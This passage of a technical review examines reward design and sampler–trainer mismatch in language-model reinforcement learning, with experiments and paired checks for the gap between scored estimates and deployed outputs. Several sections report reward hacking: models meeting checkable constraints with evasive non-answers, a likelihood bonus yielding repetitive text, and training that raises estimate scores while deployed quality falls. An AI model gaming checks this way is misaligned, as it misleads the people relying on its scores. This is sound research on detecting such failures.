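MRT's gains over the starting models are two to three times those of GRPO, but its lead over GRPO is only about one point on average. Its largest lead on AIME 2024, 2.7 points, is less than one problem out of 30. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the extra computation MRT uses in training. MRT's efficiency advantage is clearer, since models trained on final answers alone needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy.

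### When early correctness leads to early commitment

Suppose a model can either guess quickly or work carefully, and a draft made before any reasoning is right 10% of the time. The chance that a draft is right then develops as follows:

| Approach | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 (final) | Average | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
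| Careful work | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Rewarding every correct draft favours the guess, although it leads to a worse final answer, while rewarding total progress favours careful work. But crediting each block only for its own progress has the same flaw as it did with image previews: the guess gains 0.4 in the first block and careful work gains nothing. MRT's formal objective has this weakness because it takes the earlier blocks from a previous version of the model and so credits only the newest block. The reward for the final answer offsets this weakness as long as α is below 1, since the first block is then worth 0.5 + 0.4α for the guess and 0.9 for careful work.

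Qu and colleagues also evaluate models by regret, the average amount by which draft accuracy falls short of 100% as the reasoning gets longer. In the example, the guess has a regret of 0.5 and careful work has 0.6, so a method can have lower regret but a worse final answer. Similarly, DeepScaleR's accuracy rose after its developers increased the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 during training, but the earlier version had lower regret at nearly every length. Low regret is useful if the service may cut the model off at any time. MRT had the lowest regret in Qu and colleagues' tests, even at twice the length used in training.

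The length penalty in the table, which rewards brevity directly, lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points, probably because it favours stopping even when more reasoning would help. The GRPO version of MRT, which favours stopping only when further reasoning doesn't improve the answer, shortened responses slightly without losing accuracy.

### Intermediate answers that users see

Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to alternate between reasoning and answering parts of a question. Their training data, logic puzzles and questions that require several facts, came with correct answers to the parts. They compared several ways of rewarding those intermediate answers in a model with 1.5 billion weights:

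| Reward for intermediate answers | Average accuracy of final answers on five test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Always, for each right answer | 39.2% |
| Conditional, for each right answer | 47.8% |
| Conditional, only if all are right | 48.9% |
| Conditional, with more for early right answers | 50.1% |

The conditional rewards applied only if the final answer was right, the format was valid, and accuracy in the current batch had not fallen noticeably below that of the previous one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unconditional reward led the model to get intermediate answers right at the expense of the final one. The 2.4-point loss with that reward may be due to chance, especially as they chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score. The gains from conditional rewards are much larger, and the best result came from giving larger rewards for earlier correct answers. Rewarding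 correct early answers therefore seems safe when a wrong final answer cancels the reward.

Users see these intermediate answers, so they are part of the deployed output. If the unconditional reward did harm, the cause was reward error, because the rule gave too much weight to the intermediate answers.

### The probability of a reference answer

Another shortcut has the model generate its complete reasoning but not its final answer. The program places a known reference answer after the reasoning and computes the probability that the model would have written it. This takes one run of the network, because the program already has all the tokens and doesn't need to generate them one by one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in their method, VeriFree.

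Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, a for a sampled answer and a* for the reference. An exact-match rule gives 1 if a = a* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its expected score is

E[1(a = a*)] = Σₐ π(a | x, z) · 1(a = a*) = π(a* | x, z)

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for a*, so the sum equals the probability of a*. Averaging over the reasoning keeps the two sides equal, so this probability is an unbiased estimate of the exact-match score. The gap is zero if the service samples answers from the same probabilities.

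The estimate is also less noisy. With p for the probability of the reference answer,

variance of the sampled score = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The second term is the variance that comes from sampling an answer, and using p directly removes it. If p is 0.2 for half of the reasoning attempts and 0.8 for the other half, the total variance drops from 0.25 to 0.09. Zhou and colleagues prove that using p never makes the gradient estimate noisier and usually makes it less noisy.

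Joining the reference answer to the reasoning can produce a sequence of tokens that the model would not have generated, because the last character before the answer may belong to a different token depending on what follows. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning one character earlier, where tokens always separate. Training was unstable without this change.

Three models were trained on questions from many subjects with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a second language model checked the answers. For the two smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

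### Logarithms and per-token averages

The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so it can be extremely small. Some methods therefore use its logarithm, and others average the token probabilities. Neither equals the exact-match score on average, so either can rank models differently from that score.

Suppose there are two prompts, one with a one-token reference answer and one with a two-token reference answer. Three versions of a model give the reference tokens these probabilities:

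| Version | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability | Mean per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | **0.455** | −2.36 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.40 | **−0.92** | 0.53 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.02, 1.0 | 0.41 | −2.07 | **0.66** |

Each measure ranks a different version first. If the service samples answers, A is right most often, 45.5% of the time. B ranks first by the logarithm, which heavily penalizes the near-zero probabilities of A and C on the second prompt. C ranks first by the per-token average because the second token is certain once the program has supplied the first, even though the model would almost never write the first token itself.

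The best version also depends on how the service picks tokens. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token. If no other token is more likely than the reference token under B, B gets both prompts right every time, while A probably gets only the first. B is then the best version, and it scores higher than A by the logarithm but not by the plain probability.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the reference answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a single token can change the product greatly. Raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, which removes much of the credit for tokens that are easy to predict. When they replaced the average with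 the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model had scored before training. Their reference answers had no length limit, unlike those of Zhou and colleagues.

The logarithm also changes what the model learns from bad reasoning. One part of the gradient makes useful reasoning more likely, and another makes the reference answer more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote. Training on the plain probability p gives the second part a weight of p, while training on the logarithm always gives it a weight of 1. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples when the answer is 6. The logarithm still trains the model at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which they suspect teaches it to disregard its own conclusions.

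JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), compromises by averaging the probabilities from several reasoning attempts before taking the logarithm. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one attempt and 0.01 after another, the average of the logarithms is −2.36, but the logarithm of the average is −0.79. One failed attempt therefore lowers the result much less.

### The comparison at Meta

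Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards at Meta's research laboratory FAIR. They trained two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 3 billion weights, and used four data sets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, have long answers.

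On the mathematics problems, they measured exact matches with both greedy and sampled answers. Each cell gives the greedy result first, in per cent, averaged over two runs:

| Model and data | Check of a sampled answer | Plain probability | Per-token average | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
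| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

All the rewards did about equally well with greedy decoding. With sampling, the plain probability stayed within about two points of the direct check, as the proof would suggest, but the log-probability fell 7 to 13 points behind. A developer who trains on log-probabilities should therefore use greedy decoding for the final answer, or at least measure accuracy with the settings used in deployment.

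Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, also evaluated with greedy decoding and found a similar result in mathematics and science. Models trained on log-probabilities averaged 31.49%, compared with 31.48% for models trained on a right-or-wrong reward. On general knowledge and reasoning, the models trained on log-probabilities scored higher, at 36.37% against 34.56%.

Log-probability rewards led to clearly lower perplexity, which measures how surprising the reference answer is to the model. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' mathematics tests, perplexity was between 1.6 and 2.3 after training on log-probabilities, between 6 and 15 with plain probabilities, and between 8 and 35 with the direct check. The last two rewards are nearly the same whether the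 model gives the right answer a small chance or none, so they don't discourage it from being confidently wrong.

On long answers, using the plain probability as the reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. On NuminaProof, Llama's perplexity stayed at 3.62 with this reward, while log-probability rewards lowered it to 3.04. On Alpaca, the plain probability worsened Llama's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84. The estimate is still unbiased for long answers, but the exact-match rule only rewards reproducing the reference word for word, which almost no model would do when the reference is long.

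Log-probability rewards avoided that problem, but the models nearly stopped reasoning. On NuminaProof, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5, counting formatting tokens. Their perplexity then matched that of models trained to write the reference answer without reasoning. On the mathematics problems, reasoning also got shorter at first but later recovered.

A likely cause is that, among attempts at the same proof, longer reasoning tended to give the reference a lower log-probability. The team found this pattern in 1,000 reasoning attempts sampled for each of 100 problems before training. Across all the attempts pooled together, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive. As with image previews, the comparison within a prompt is the relevant one, because training compares attempts at the same prompt.

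Penalties for short reasoning or for drifting from the original model kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried first training the model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched training without reasoning. They note that JEPO eventually outperformed training without reasoning in its original experiments, which trained for about ten times as long.

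For the long answers, the comparison measured only the probability the models assigned to the reference answers. The models predicted each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use they predict from the tokens they have already written. A lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that the models write better proofs.

### Answers with many acceptable wordings

Exact matching gives no credit for a right answer written differently from the reference. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and users would also accept "1.6". After one piece of reasoning, the model writes "1.6" with probability 0.7 and "8/5" with probability 0.2. After another, it writes "8/5" with probability 0.5 and is otherwise wrong. Users would accept the answer 90% of the time after the first and 50% of the time after the second, but the scores are 0.2 and 0.5. This is reward error, because sampling answers and checking them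 for an exact match would give the same average scores.

If the developer can list all the acceptable wordings, adding up their probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that the answer is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with several equivalent answers for each mathematics problem, and results improved only slightly. Short mathematical answers have few variants, so this result is weak evidence about questions that people can answer in many ways.

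A language model that judges answers can accept other wordings, but it can also accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes VeriFree as avoiding those false acceptances but introducing false rejections like those of exact matching. The per-token average is more lenient. On general questions, it scores about 0.90 for how reliably it ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Rule-based checkers score 0.61, and a model trained to check answers scores 0.69. But these figures come from a fixed model's responses, whereas the model that supplies the probabilities changes during training. *DARL* (2026) points out that such methods assume capable models give consistent outputs and can evaluate them.

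### Rewarding the likelihood of the response itself

A reference answer is fixed text, so the model can't raise its score by choosing text that is easier to predict. It can if the reward is the likelihood of its own response. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tried this reward as a remedy for responses that meet a requirement a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers, but don't answer the request. One such response, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, was just "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

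The team expected useful answers to be more likely than such evasions under the original model when it saw only the request, without the added requirement. They therefore gave responses that met at least some of the requirements a bonus proportional to

exp(average log-probability per token)

After training with this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B produced long, repetitive text. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. Quality, which another language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

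Repetition raises the average log-probability per token because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. If 100 ordinary tokens average −1.5 and 900 repeated ones average −0.1, the whole response averages −0.24.

This is a reward error, not a gap between the estimate and the deployed output. The program used a fixed copy of the original model to score the complete response that a user would receive, so the estimate and the deployed output were the same text and had the same score. The scoring rule was wrong because it treated predictable text as good text.

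The team's remedy limits the bonus to a range of likelihoods. For each prompt, the original model writes one response with the added requirement and one without it, and their likelihoods set the lower and upper limits. Responses above the upper limit get no bonus, even if they pass the check. With both limits, the share of responses that met the requirements rose from 22.2% to 28.8%, while quality stayed at about 4.0. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens.

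## Fast samplers in language-model reinforcement learning

The scored text may differ from what the trained model would write for a user, even when the model finishes its reasoning and a program checks the final answer. In reinforcement learning, one engine usually writes the text and another computes the weight updates. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM, writes many responses at once, adding one token at a time to each. The trainer processes all the tokens of each finished response in parallel and keeps the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

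Developers use a separate sampler because generation takes most of the training time. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement in which generation took about 80% of each training round. They ran the sampler's main layers with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which sped up generation by 10–20% for a model with 8 billion weights and by 30–50% for one with 30 billion.

In practice, a token's probability under the sampler, q, differs from its probability under the trainer, p, even though both engines are supposed to run the same model.

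### Where the difference comes from

Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In a 4-bit format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). The sampler and the trainer add the same numbers in different orders.

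Lower precision makes the rounding coarser. The next representable number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16, 1.008 in BF16 (the usual 16-bit format for training), and 1.125 in the FP8 format that Qiu and colleagues use for the sampler.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny difference can change which ones it picks. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two engines' outputs before the final conversion to probabilities. In an ordinary model, the differences stayed close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but a few were very large, and the very large ones became more common when the engines chose different experts in more layers.

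The sampler's weights can also be out of date. Many systems keep all the hardware busy by letting the sampler generate text while the trainer updates the weights. Some agent tasks finish in minutes and others take days, so a batch can contain text from several older versions of the model.

Which engine is closer to the deployed model depends on the cause:

| Cause of the difference | Closer to the deployed model |
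|---|---|
| Rounding order | The sampler, if the service runs the same engine |
| Low precision | The sampler, if the service uses the same precision; otherwise usually the trainer |
| Expert routing | The sampler, if the service runs the same engine at the same precision |
| Stale weights | The trainer, because the service gets the newest weights |

### Weights tuned for the wrong engine

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out that the best weights for the trainer may not be the best for the engine that serves users. Many corrections for the mismatch adjust the update to improve the text that the trainer's probabilities would produce. If the service runs the sampler's engine, such a correction improves an estimate of what users receive, even though the program scored real output.

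With BF16 in both engines, the most stable correction Qi and colleagues tested reached 95% accuracy on its training problems and 34% on AIME 2024, while training with FP16 reached 99% and 39%. They attribute the lower scores to this deployment gap, but the correction also learns slowly because its updates are noisy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Another of their tests suggests that rounding alone has little effect on accuracy before reinforcement learning begins. They ran the same model in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit precision on two sets of competition problems, each with two length limits. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between formats, and no format was consistently best. Training could still widen the difference.

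### Drift

The mismatch also distorts the update. Suppose the model has one weight and must choose between "yes" and "no". The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler picks "yes" 60% of the time. Raising the weight slightly changes the logarithm of p at a rate of 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". If both answers earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, yet the average update is

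0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

Training therefore makes "yes" more likely only because the sampler gives it a higher probability than the trainer does. If both answers earned −1, the update would be −0.1 and would move the trainer's probabilities away from the sampler's.

In general, let s be the gradient of log p for the chosen token and A the advantage. At any point in a response, Marek and Ryabinin split the average update into two parts:

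E_q[A · s] = E_q[A] · E_q[s] + Cov_q(A, s)

The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other part, the drift, depends on the rewards only through their average. When p equals q, the average of s is zero and the drift disappears.

GRPO reduces drift by subtracting the group's average reward, but doesn't remove it. The advantages for each prompt average zero, but they still tend to be positive after a promising start, where drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler, and negative after a mistake, where drift pushes the trainer away.

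The system regularly copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler. If the sampler's rounding keeps favouring "yes", the sampler's probability of "yes" rises along with the trainer's and stays above it, so the drift continues. A fixed sampler would do limited harm, because the drift in the example would stop once the trainer also gave "yes" a probability of 0.6.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by adding a small, constant offset to the sampler's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the sampler never changed, but when the sampler kept receiving new weights, training was less stable than with any other reward scheme. In a similar test with a larger offset, training was stable only with methods that removed the drift.

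### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of the engine from the effect of old weights. They compute a third probability, p_old, by running the trainer with the sampler's weights:

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from updates the sampler hasn't received. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines.

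The discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token, or roughly 2% of a token's probability, throughout a 40-step run with an FP8 sampler, while the lag with a stale sampler grew about a hundredfold. Each update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which biases the next update, and that bias can move the trainer further still. Copying the new weights to the sampler resets the lag to zero.

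The discrepancy may grow in longer runs. Qi and colleagues found that it grew before every collapse they observed, and Qiu and colleagues saw it rise steadily in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by its importance weight, k = p/q. In the yes-or-no example, "yes" gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and "no" gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average update becomes

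0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0

Weighting removes the drift, but the weights can be very large. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the sampler gives it 0.001, its weight k is 100. The token appears about once in 1,000 draws and then counts as much as 100 tokens of weight 1, so the update varies greatly from batch to batch.

The effective sample size measures this loss of information. As a share of the batch, it is 1/E_q[k²]. It is 96% in the yes-or-no example. In the rare-token example it is only about 9%, assuming the other tokens have the same relative probabilities under both engines.

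Weighting whole responses is harder still, because the weights of all the tokens multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the response has a weight of about 21,000. Many methods therefore weight each token separately. This corrects for differences in the probability of each token, but not in the probability of the text before it.

Several methods accept some bias in return for less variance:

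- **Truncation** caps the weight, often at 2. In the yes-or-no example, a cap of 1.1 would leave a drift of 0.03.
- **Masking** drops tokens whose weights are too large or, in some versions, too small.
- **Score centering**, from Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the sampler's average of s, which statisticians call the score. In the example this average is 0.1, so "yes" contributes 0.4 instead of 0.5 and "no" contributes −0.6 instead of −0.5. The average is again zero, without any large weights.

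Score centering still estimates the useful part of the update from the sampler's probabilities, which is a problem when the trainer's probabilities have moved far from the sampler's. It also requires the sampler's probabilities for tokens that weren't sampled. Storing all of them for 1,024 long responses would take about 20 terabytes, but keeping only those for the 128 most likely tokens at each position worked just as well in tests.

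### Calibrated caps

A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu and colleagues show this with the identity

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]. In their measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on p. But the same ε changes k much more when p is small.

Their method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore caps e^ε at 1 + λ, which is the same as capping k at 1 + λ(1 − p). The table uses their setting of λ = 2.3 and an e^ε of 5:

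| p | Exact weight | With a fixed cap of 2 | With the calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.60 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The fixed cap puts most of its bias on uncertain tokens. The calibrated cap spreads the bias more evenly, and its total bias was lower by Yu and colleagues' measure (0.0064 compared with 0.0078). It also added less variance than exact weights (0.0081 compared with 0.0132).

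They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and tested them on five sets of problems. Average accuracy was 34.8%, 37.2% and 69.9% with calibrated caps, and 31.0%, 35.8% and 68.3% without correction. Calibrated caps beat the best alternative by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and that lead may depend on the value of λ. For the first model, every other positive λ they tried gave 34.1% or less, which is below the 34.2% from a masking method.

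### The same corrections under two kinds of mismatch

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared corrections on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They ran each configuration three times, for 40 steps each time. One sampler used FP8 with up-to-date weights, another used BF16 but kept the initial weights for the whole run, and a third used FP8 with the initial weights.

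The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date BF16 sampler. The other results were:

| Correction | FP8 sampler | Stale sampler | Stale FP8 sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Truncated weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

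Of the three corrections, score centering worked best for the FP8 sampler, where it matched ordinary training, but worst for the stale sampler. Centering removes the drift from a constant discrepancy, but it leaves part of the bias from the lag, which feeds back into later updates. Importance weights remove much of this bias as long as the weights stay moderate.

The stale sampler's weights never changed, so its accuracy should have stayed near 8% whatever happened to the trained model. The trained model's accuracy fell to 0.2% without correction and rose to 32% with both corrections. A developer who looked only at the rewards for the sampler's outputs could not have told these runs apart.

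Importance weights failed on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. At step 11, their effective sample size fell below half of the batch, and the model began to diverge from the one that ordinary training produced. By step 40, its accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, from 33.4% before training.

Li and colleagues' own method centers the numerical discrepancy, limits the ratio p/p_old, and sends the new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size of that ratio falls below half. The method reached 51.9% accuracy on the larger model, close to the 57.6% from ordinary training, with only one extra transfer of weights per run. Without these transfers, two of three runs ended below the starting accuracy. The models in those runs had shifted towards tokens that the stale sampler almost never produced, so no correction to the sampler's text could fix the problem.

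### Matching the precision

A developer can also reduce the mismatch itself. Qi and colleagues switched both engines from BF16 to FP16, which rounds eight times more finely but covers a much smaller range of values. This made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

One test of the effect on training used 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding truncated weights for each token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. With FP16, even a simple policy gradient with untruncated weights came close to 100%. A BF16 trainer with a 32-bit sampler was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

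FP16 helped much less in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where it raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points over uncorrected BF16. Their uncorrected runs all ended above the starting model, so there was less instability to remove. FP16 also doesn't guarantee that both engines choose the same experts.

With FP8, using the same number format in the trainer and sampler can matter more than keeping either one at higher precision. Qiu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using truncated importance weights in every run. With a BF16 trainer and an FP8 sampler, the mismatch grew until training crashed at around step 700. When both used FP8, accuracy stayed close to that of an all-BF16 run. The researchers still kept the router in BF16. They also needed a wider-range FP8 format for gradients, because training with a narrower-range one collapsed after about 500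 steps. If a service runs the model in BF16, the FP8 sampler's text would still be an estimate of what users receive.

Mixed precision doesn't always make training unstable. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model of the same type with an FP8 sampler for 800 steps, and training remained stable even without correction. When they also stored the sampler's attention data in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. With either score centering or truncated weights, it remained stable and reached training accuracies of 52% and 51%, respectively. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that drift accumulates slowly when the mismatch is mild, so instability may not appear in a short run. Their experiments use a severe mismatch as a substitute for longer training, which is reasonable but doesn't provide direct evidence about long runs.

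### Agents with a shortened history

An agent that takes many actions can produce more text than the model can handle well, so the surrounding software often removes or summarizes old steps. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the mismatch that results if the trainer then computes probabilities from the full history. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.6 given the shortened history and has 0.3 given the full one. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the original one is 0.5 before any weight has changed, and the update treats this as a change in the model.

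The remedy is to save exactly what the model saw at each decision and train on that. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that operate computers. The system starts a new training segment whenever the software rewrites the history, and adjusts the weighting so that an attempt doesn't count more because it has more segments.

Correct bookkeeping doesn't restore information that the agent has lost. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail. Without that information, the agents repeated work they had already done, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A penalty on length would not have restored the missing information.

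*Agent World Model* (2026) measured the effect of changing the history after training. It trained a 4-billion-weight model with either the full history or only the last three turns, then tested each version both ways on customer-service tasks. The untrained model completed 15.8% of the tasks.

| History in training | Tested with the last three turns | Tested with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Last three turns | 22.6% | 9.4% |
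| Full | 16.1% | 15.9% |

The agent trained with a short history performed best, but only when the service also shortened the history. With the full history, the same weights did worse than the untrained model.

### Is any of this exploitation?

Most of these failures are bias and instability rather than exploitation. If the service uses the sampler's engine and the newest weights, the scored text is what users receive. There is then no gap to exploit, and the error is in the update. Drift also depends on the average reward, not on whether text scores better in one engine than in the other. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, accuracy on the sampler's own text fell during the collapse, whereas exploitation would have raised it.

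Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that something closer to exploitation can occur. They write the objective that training follows as the intended one plus an extra term, which depends on how each token's contribution varies with q/p. Training might then raise the total by changing the mismatch instead of improving the answers. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, truncated importance weights slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved accuracy on validation problems, which fits this account. But the experiment measured differences in probability and didn't test whether the sampler's text came to score higher than the deployed model's.

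The agent results look more like exploitation. If a service keeps the full history, runs with only three turns of history are estimates of its output. Training on these runs raised their success rate but lowered that of the deployed agent. However, *Agent World Model* reports only one result for the untrained model, so we don't know how large the gap was before training. The deployed agent also didn't get worse on a test of tool use, where the untrained model scored 54.9%. After training with three turns, the model scored 64.5% with the short history and 61.9% with the full one, so most of the improvement carried over.

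## Detecting the gap and correcting for it

To find out whether training widens the gap, a developer can run a paired check that starts before training and continues throughout:

1. Set aside prompts that training never uses, and fix several seeds for each.
2. For every prompt and seed, make the estimate exactly as training makes it, then produce the deployed output.
3. Score both with the same rule and record the difference, d = R(ŷ) − R(y).
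4. Compute the mean of d, which estimates the gap, and its standard deviation. Within each prompt, also compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.
5. Repeat at regular intervals with the same prompts and seeds.

If an image sampler adds no randomness, the preview and the finished picture share the same starting noise, so d measures only the effect of the shortcut. Text outputs are harder to pair. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same language model on two machines, always taking the most likely token. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in different orders.

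Kaplan therefore generates two responses per prompt from the reference model and compares each alternative with their average. The two reference responses should score the same on average, so the spread of their differences measures the noise. With another language model as the judge, rating responses from 1 to 7, this spread was 0.94 points, while the judge's own inconsistency added only about 0.26 points per rating. Adding prompts would reduce the noise much more than improving the judge would. Averaging several responses per prompt also reduces noise, and in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) it cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

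The check can also contain bugs. Kaplan's experiments include a setting that should make no difference by construction, and it exposed two programming errors during development. A developer who trains on previews can run a similar test by making the preview at the last step of a deterministic sampler, where it is identical to the finished picture. A developer who trains on truncated rollouts can set the limit longer than any rollout. If the mean of d is not zero in these cases, the check is faulty.

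### How many pairs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models. Applied to the paired check, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of d and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. A 5% risk of a false alarm gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ gives z₂ = 0.84. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, n is about 283 pairs. At 50 steps per picture, that takes about 14,000 runs of the network. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many pairs.

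Pairing accounts for much of this precision. If each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, a σ of 0.3 implies a correlation of 0.82 between them. If the estimates and the deployed outputs came from unrelated prompts, the same test would need about 1,570 of each.

Several common situations require more than 283 pairs:

- **Comparing two checkpoints.** The formula assumes a fixed reference value, such as zero. If both gaps are measurements on separate prompts, each needs 566 pairs. Reusing the prompts and seeds brings this back to 283 if each pair's differences at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5.
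- **Using several seeds per prompt.** Differences for the same prompt tend to be similar. With four seeds per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their differences, the check needs 708 pairs from 177 prompts.
- **Checking repeatedly.** Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.25% keeps the overall risk below 5%, but takes 538 pairs.

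Ignoring that questions are related can make results look much more precise than they are. On one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for this tripled Miller's standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To avoid this problem, the paper resamples each question together with all its variants.

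Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there is none. Kaplan chooses the largest acceptable difference before the experiment and calls two settings equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. With 283 pairs and σ = 0.3, the interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the mean. A developer who can tolerate a gap of 0.05 would need a measured gap of no more than about 0.02 to call the settings equivalent.

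### Reading the results over time

The gap can grow when the estimate's score rises or when the deployed output's score falls, so the gap alone is not enough to interpret a training run.

| What changes during training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise and the gap stays steady | The estimate is off by a constant amount but still a useful guide |
| The estimate's score rises, the deployed output's score doesn't | Exploitation |
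| Both rise, but the estimate's score rises faster | Real improvement, with some exploitation |
| The estimate's score stays level, the deployed output's score falls | Drift that the training score barely registers |
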